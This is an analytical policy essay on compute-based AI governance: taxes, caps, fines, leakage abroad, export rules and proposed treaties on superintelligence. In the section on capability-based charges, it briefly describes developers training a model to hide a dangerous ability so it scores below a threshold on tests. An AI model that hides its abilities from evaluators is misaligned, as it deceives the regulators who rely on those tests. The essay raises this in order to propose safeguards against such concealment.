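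### Why GPT-5 used less compute

OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably the first in its series to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if OpenAI had followed its earlier pattern. Instead, OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09.

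No tax or ban pushed OpenAI to cut training compute for GPT-5. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that he believed OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5 because it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. If he was right, OpenAI chose a smaller model because it was the better investment. GPT-5 shows that a leading developer can make a large advance while cutting compute, but not how much more it would cut if a government charged for compute. The reduction may also have been temporary. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would not repeat it, but outsiders cannot check this without a sound estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute.

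### Chinese developers under export controls

US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, are the closest existing test of a limit on compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

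*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) credits China's open approach, in which most developers publish their models and others build on them. Scarce compute probably helped too. Epoch AI argues that scarcity pushes developers to try risky ideas that save compute, and praises two of DeepSeek's inventions. But OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, developed many of the most important advances, including modern language models and reasoning models. Larger companies can also copy whatever smaller ones publish.

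A rough calculation shows how much of the Chinese record needs a special explanation. If two developers use equally good methods and both increase their compute at the same rate, the one with less compute will trail by

lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth in compute × yearly efficiency gain).

With a tenfold compute gap and fivefold annual growth in compute, the expected lag is about 10 months if efficiency improves threefold a year and 8 months if it improves sixfold. The observed lag of seven months is only slightly shorter, so Chinese developers need not have been unusually efficient. Distillation could account for the difference, as could smuggled chips, which make the real gap smaller. The tenfold figure also compares total spending by a few companies, not final training runs.

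A deterrent that left a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute might therefore set it back by less than a year. The delay would grow if the developer's compute stayed fixed while its rivals' kept increasing. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

### Hooker's warning in 2024

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker doubted that training compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised relevant problems but overlooked that thresholds serve as a first filter, which regulators can adjust. They also thought post-training was unlikely to let a model match one pre-trained with many times more compute.

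That last prediction soon looked weaker. Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates that post-training had grown from about 1% of a model's training compute to between 10% and 20%. GPT-5's gains then came mainly from post-training. Hooker's warning about obsolescence has held up better, especially if McCandlish is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

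Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds still works for laws that use one to decide who must file reports, because missing a few models does limited damage, but it does not justify using one to impose a large tax or a ban.

### Four repairs

Governments could respond to substitution by changing the compute threshold or by basing the charge on something other than training compute. The table shows how four such changes would affect each instrument.

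| Repair | Tax | Cap | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the line each year | The rate per FLOP must rise as well | Permits must shrink and expire | A fixed fine can stay the same |
| Charge all research compute | Covers experiments and final runs | Limits each company's yearly total | Punishes research above an allowance |
| Test for capability | The bill rises with the score | Officials must predict scores before training | A high score triggers the fine |
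| Cover companies by research spending | Compute and data cost the same to use | Limits whole research budgets | Punishes spending above a set budget |

If efficiency improves threefold a year, the government would have to lower a 10^26 FLOP threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years to keep covering the same capabilities. A developer could then match the example run with 1.85 × 10^25 FLOP and would owe about $15 million under the flat tax, because it would pay the same rate on far fewer operations. To keep the bill at $400 million, the government would also have to raise the rate 27-fold. Under a cap, it would have to cut the number of permits just as fast and stop developers from saving old ones, since a developer could use last year's permit to train a more capable model this year.

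A schedule can also be wrong. If officials assumed threefold progress a year and the true rate was sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. If they overestimated progress, the threshold would catch models that posed little danger. Even an accurate schedule would cover more start-ups and universities each year, since a run at the new threshold would cost less than $4 million. Heim and Koessler describe this as a reason to raise the threshold at the same time as efficiency gives a reason to lower it. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that developers would eventually be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors.

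Officials could instead tax "effective compute", meaning training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen date. A developer would then save nothing on the tax by using better methods, but the tax would depend on the estimated gain. For a model trained a year later with 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the flat tax would be $400 million at a sixfold gain, but could range from nothing to about $4 billion across the estimates that Ho and colleagues give. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use the measure until researchers agree on how to calculate it.

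A charge on all research compute would make it more expensive to run experiments that look for substitutes for training compute. At the rates used here, the flat tax would have added nearly $5 billion to the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Barnett's results suggest that many improvements would still appear, because researchers can find them with a few chips. The charge would fall on safety research unless the law exempted it, and an exemption would tempt developers to label other work as safety research. The charge would not apply to spending on data.

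A charge on what a model can do removes the reward for using less compute, but it gives developers a reason to make their models score badly on tests. If a $400 million tax begins at a certain score, a developer avoids it by keeping its model just below that score. The developer could permanently remove the dangerous ability, as the government wants, or train the model to hide it, and officials would struggle to tell which it had done. The developer could also choose easy tests. Heim and Koessler note that proving a model lacks an ability is hard even when developers test honestly.

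Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would avoid looking for dangerous abilities or disclosing them. The law could apply the highest rate to untested models, so that developers gain nothing by not looking. It could also use independent testers, count a model's best result and impose a separate penalty for concealment.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply safety rules, not a tax or a ban, to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. If a government taxed such spending above $1 billion at 10%, a developer that moved $300 million from chips to data would still owe the same amount. The tax would also cover researchers' salaries and safety work, so it would discourage AI research in general, not only dangerous training. A large fixed fine at $1 billion would lead some companies to keep their spending just below that amount.

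Companies might also split their research among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this with the tests of common control that banking regulators already use, since so few companies are near the frontier. They worry more that small companies could someday build models that help people make biological weapons. A rule for large spenders would not cover those companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, though they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

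## What stops the largest training runs from moving abroad?

A charge or a ban in one country gives developers a reason to train somewhere else. Economists call this leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to a place where the restriction does not apply. Leakage can also occur when foreign competitors train larger models because they face less competition from the restricted developer.

If a US tax reduced training at home by 10^27 FLOP and training abroad rose by 4 × 10^26 FLOP in response, the leakage rate would be 40%. If harm is proportional to compute, the tax would still achieve 60% of the intended reduction in harm. But if one very large model could cause a disaster, the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is as dangerous in Malaysia as in Texas, and more dangerous if its developer guards it less well there.

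### When moving pays

A developer will move a run instead of paying a charge if

charge avoided > extra cost of computing abroad + cost of delay + cost of weaker security.

If computing costs 20% more abroad, moving adds $100 million to the cost of the example run. An extra 5% chance that thieves copy the model and wipe out the assumed $3 billion private gain would add an expected loss of $150 million. If the $3 billion would otherwise arrive evenly over one year, before rivals catch up, each month of delay costs another $250 million.

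| Rule at home | Cost of staying | Longest delay at which moving still pays |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tax | $400 million | About 18 days |
| Rising tax | $1.6 billion | 5.4 months |
| Ban | $3 billion | 11 months |

With these numbers, the flat tax causes leakage only if the developer can rent computing abroad almost immediately. A developer that first had to spend two years building a foreign data centre would not move this run under any of the three rules, but it might still build one for later runs. At five runs a year, it would save $750 million annually by avoiding the flat tax, so leakage could start slowly and grow.

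The need for chips and power limits how quickly a developer could move a training run abroad. To finish the example run in three months, a developer would need about 112,000 H100 chips and 160 megawatts at one site, or at several sites with fast connections between them. But building at home is getting harder. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* counts more than 500 data-centre moratoriums across the United States, each of which makes foreign sites more attractive.

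Computing has already moved in response to US rules. As Washington tightened controls on chip exports to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. American developers might respond less strongly to a tax, because they could still train at home by paying it.

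### Taxing by home or by place of sale

A government can reduce leakage by taxing its own companies wherever they train. An American developer would then owe $400 million whether it did the example run in Texas or Malaysia. It could avoid the tax by moving its headquarters, but if a company worth $400 billion lost even 1% of its value in the move, it would lose $4 billion, ten times the tax. A new company could avoid the tax more easily by starting abroad. The tax also wouldn't apply to foreign competitors, which might expand as American companies held back.

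A charge based on the place of sale covers foreign developers too, as the obligations in the EU's AI Act do. But a developer can stop selling in a country if the charge is too high. Suppose one country accounts for 40% of the example model's $3.5 billion in revenue. Without that country, the developer would earn $2.1 billion and still make $1.6 billion after paying for the run, so no charge on sales there could make the run unprofitable. Leaving would cause a loss only if the countries imposing the charge together accounted for more than 86% of the revenue. Even then, a developer could avoid the charge by training a model for its own research and not selling it.

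### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Governments can also control who gets the hardware. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

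Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The same rule covers access by companies based in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the efficiency of xAI's Grok 4, those chips would take about 37 years to complete the example run, but they would pass MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in four weeks.

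Several provisions are meant to stop companies from avoiding the limit:

- Linked data centres count as one if they share work and data as a unified whole.
- A data centre that starts serving a Chinese company above the limit needs authorisation even if its chips arrived years earlier, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already did so have 90 days to get a licence.
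- The rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of restricted companies, and a supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use if a data centre refuses to identify its customers (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).
- Commerce could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not acted on it by late November.

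American developers can still train abroad. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if suppliers report the shipments every month. It would do little to stop those companies from moving training abroad to avoid an American compute tax. The monthly reports could still help officials collect the tax, because suppliers must list how many chips went where and who will use them.

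### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He named a project in Finland that he would not allow, but gave no rate or start date and said he had not yet told his officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Only Congress can impose a tax, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. Even with a tax, companies would still have reasons to build abroad, because some governments require data to stay in their territory and distant customers get slower responses.

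Neither the rule nor the threat is meant to reduce the world's training compute. Rainey (2026) reports in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* that Trump believes the most advanced AI must stay in American hands. Gulf News quotes him urging American communities to make data centres pay, but "Don't shut them off." He would be satisfied if a company cancelled a centre in Finland and built the same one in Ohio.

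His administration has not tried to cut off all Chinese buyers either. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, but that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200 chip.

A government that wants smaller training runs could tax training equally at home and abroad, though a foreign company could still build in Finland.

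### A worldwide cap

A treaty could apply the same limit everywhere. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted one that would ban training above a global compute cap. They also wanted governments to prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) puts the cap at 10^21 FLOP and reports that governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it.

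One H100 at full speed would reach 10^21 FLOP in about 12 days, so inspectors would have to worry about single chips. The same paper reviews proposals with higher thresholds from Tolga Bilge, from Robert Trager and colleagues, and from the campaign group PauseAI. The table compares them with MIRI's draft.

| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
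| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | $1,000 | Ban |
| Bilge | 10^23 | $100,000 | Only a joint international laboratory may train, up to 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | $1 million | International safety standards apply |
| MIRI | 10^24 | $1 million | Ban |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | $10 million | Safety tests decide whether development continues |

The example run is above all of these thresholds, and most of them are lower than any in current law.

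Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The example run could go ahead if it passed the audits.

This would preserve more useful AI than a ban, but it depends on tests that are still unreliable. A model that fails a test of dangerous abilities probably does not pose the danger tested, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. Governments could therefore disagree about whether a result justified a pause, and the government whose company was ahead would have a reason to play down a bad result. Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove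 that a model is safe, which would settle doubtful cases in favour of stopping, but nobody yet knows how to prove this.

### MIRI's thresholds

MIRI's 2025 draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those from 10^22 FLOP. People could keep using larger models trained before the agreement, but developers could make only limited improvements to them because the draft would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be registered and monitored.

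MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It therefore sets the ban's threshold below the compute used to train models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP), even though it does not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. It also expects the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, during which better algorithms will make each FLOP more useful.

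Algorithms could also keep improving after the agreement begins, so MIRI would restrict research and let monitored runs use only methods that predate it. It calls the thresholds a gamble that nobody can build a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and those older methods, or with 10^22 FLOP and methods developed illegally.

A lower limit on training compute is harder to enforce. MIRI accepts that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, and that a cluster of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably. Sixteen H100s draw only about 22 kilowatts. They would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI thinks somebody might notice them in that time.

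### Enforcing the ban

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a draft treaty with the same training thresholds. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* sets out how a new international agency, the ISIA, would supervise runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:

1. Before a run starts, the government sends the agency all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and gives its staff supervised access to the data.
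2. The agency has 30 days to respond. Silence counts as approval, but the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, and governments can appeal against excessive delays.
3. During training, the agency can demand saved copies of the model, including the finished one.
4. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause that run or every run of the same kind.

A government that discovers a training run above the ban threshold must report and halt it, and needs the agency's approval to let it resume. The agency's executive council can authorise exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, by a two-thirds vote.

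These steps work when a government wants to control its own companies. They offer little protection against a government that secretly supports an illegal run, because that government would have to report it. If the agency found a violation, it would tell the other members, who would have to decide how to respond. Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the kind of disaster the treaty is meant to prevent.

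Rivals have accepted numerical limits before. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads and no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers to carry them. Limits on AI compute would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can find 16 chips in an office.

### Would the United States and China join?

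The two countries with the most advanced developers matter most. Suppose they are evenly matched, and if only one races, it gains a lead worth $8 trillion at the other's expense. Each country that races also adds a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost each country $100 trillion, which is an expected loss of $5 trillion for each. The table shows one country's payoff in trillions of dollars. The numbers are invented.

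| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −13 |
| Country races | 3 | −10 |

As in the earlier game between two developers, each side races whatever the other does. Sceptics of unilateral restraint are right in this example, because a country that holds back alone loses $13 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly argues that America's technological lead is its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump's version is "Whoever wins SI, wins," where SI means superintelligence.

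This objection doesn't apply to a shared cap that both sides obey. Each country's payoff rises from −$10 trillion to 0, and neither gives the other a lead. Each would still gain $3 trillion by cheating undetected. If the other side caught the cheating early enough to resume racing on equal terms, the cheater would end up at −$10 trillion, so cheating has a negative expected payoff once the chance of early detection exceeds 23%. Detection would deter cheating much less if it came after the cheater had already used the model to pull ahead.

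However, the countries are not evenly matched. If the United States expected to keep a lead worth $12 trillion even when both raced, racing would leave it $2 trillion better off than a treaty, while China would be $22 trillion worse off. China could offer the United States between $2 trillion and $22 trillion to sign, perhaps through trade concessions, and both would gain. If American leaders thought each country's racing added only a 1% chance of disaster, the payment would have to exceed $10 trillion. A treaty therefore becomes more likely as the leading country grows more worried about disaster or less confident of winning.

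Under MIRI's terms, the United States could keep its existing models, which would preserve part of its lead. But it would lose most of the benefit of having more and better chips, since a run of 10^24 FLOP needs few of them. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, so the cap would take away an advantage that he considers large. China might object to a freeze that left America's best models in use.

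### Countries outside the treaty

If both signed, developers could still look for another country to host their training runs. Trager and colleagues propose that an international body certify countries that meet its standards, and that members refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. Members could also deny those countries chips. A host that earned $50 million from the example run would do badly if hosting it created even a 1% chance of losing $10 billion in exports, an expected loss of $100 million.

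Sanctions would work less well if China stayed out of the agreement. Its market is large enough that a trade war would hurt the members too. China is also developing its own chips and has ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy. The more time it has to replace foreign chips, the less it would lose if the members withheld them.

### US–China talks in late 2026

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release (Reuters, 2026, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*). The United States had kept chip export controls out of the September talks on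 the alert system (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump also said both leaders wanted regulations. But he has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which seems to rule out an agency like the ISIA.

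None of the announced agreements limits training compute. An incident channel could help the two sides build trust and warn each other of accidents, but it would not let either check the size of the other's training runs. The presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
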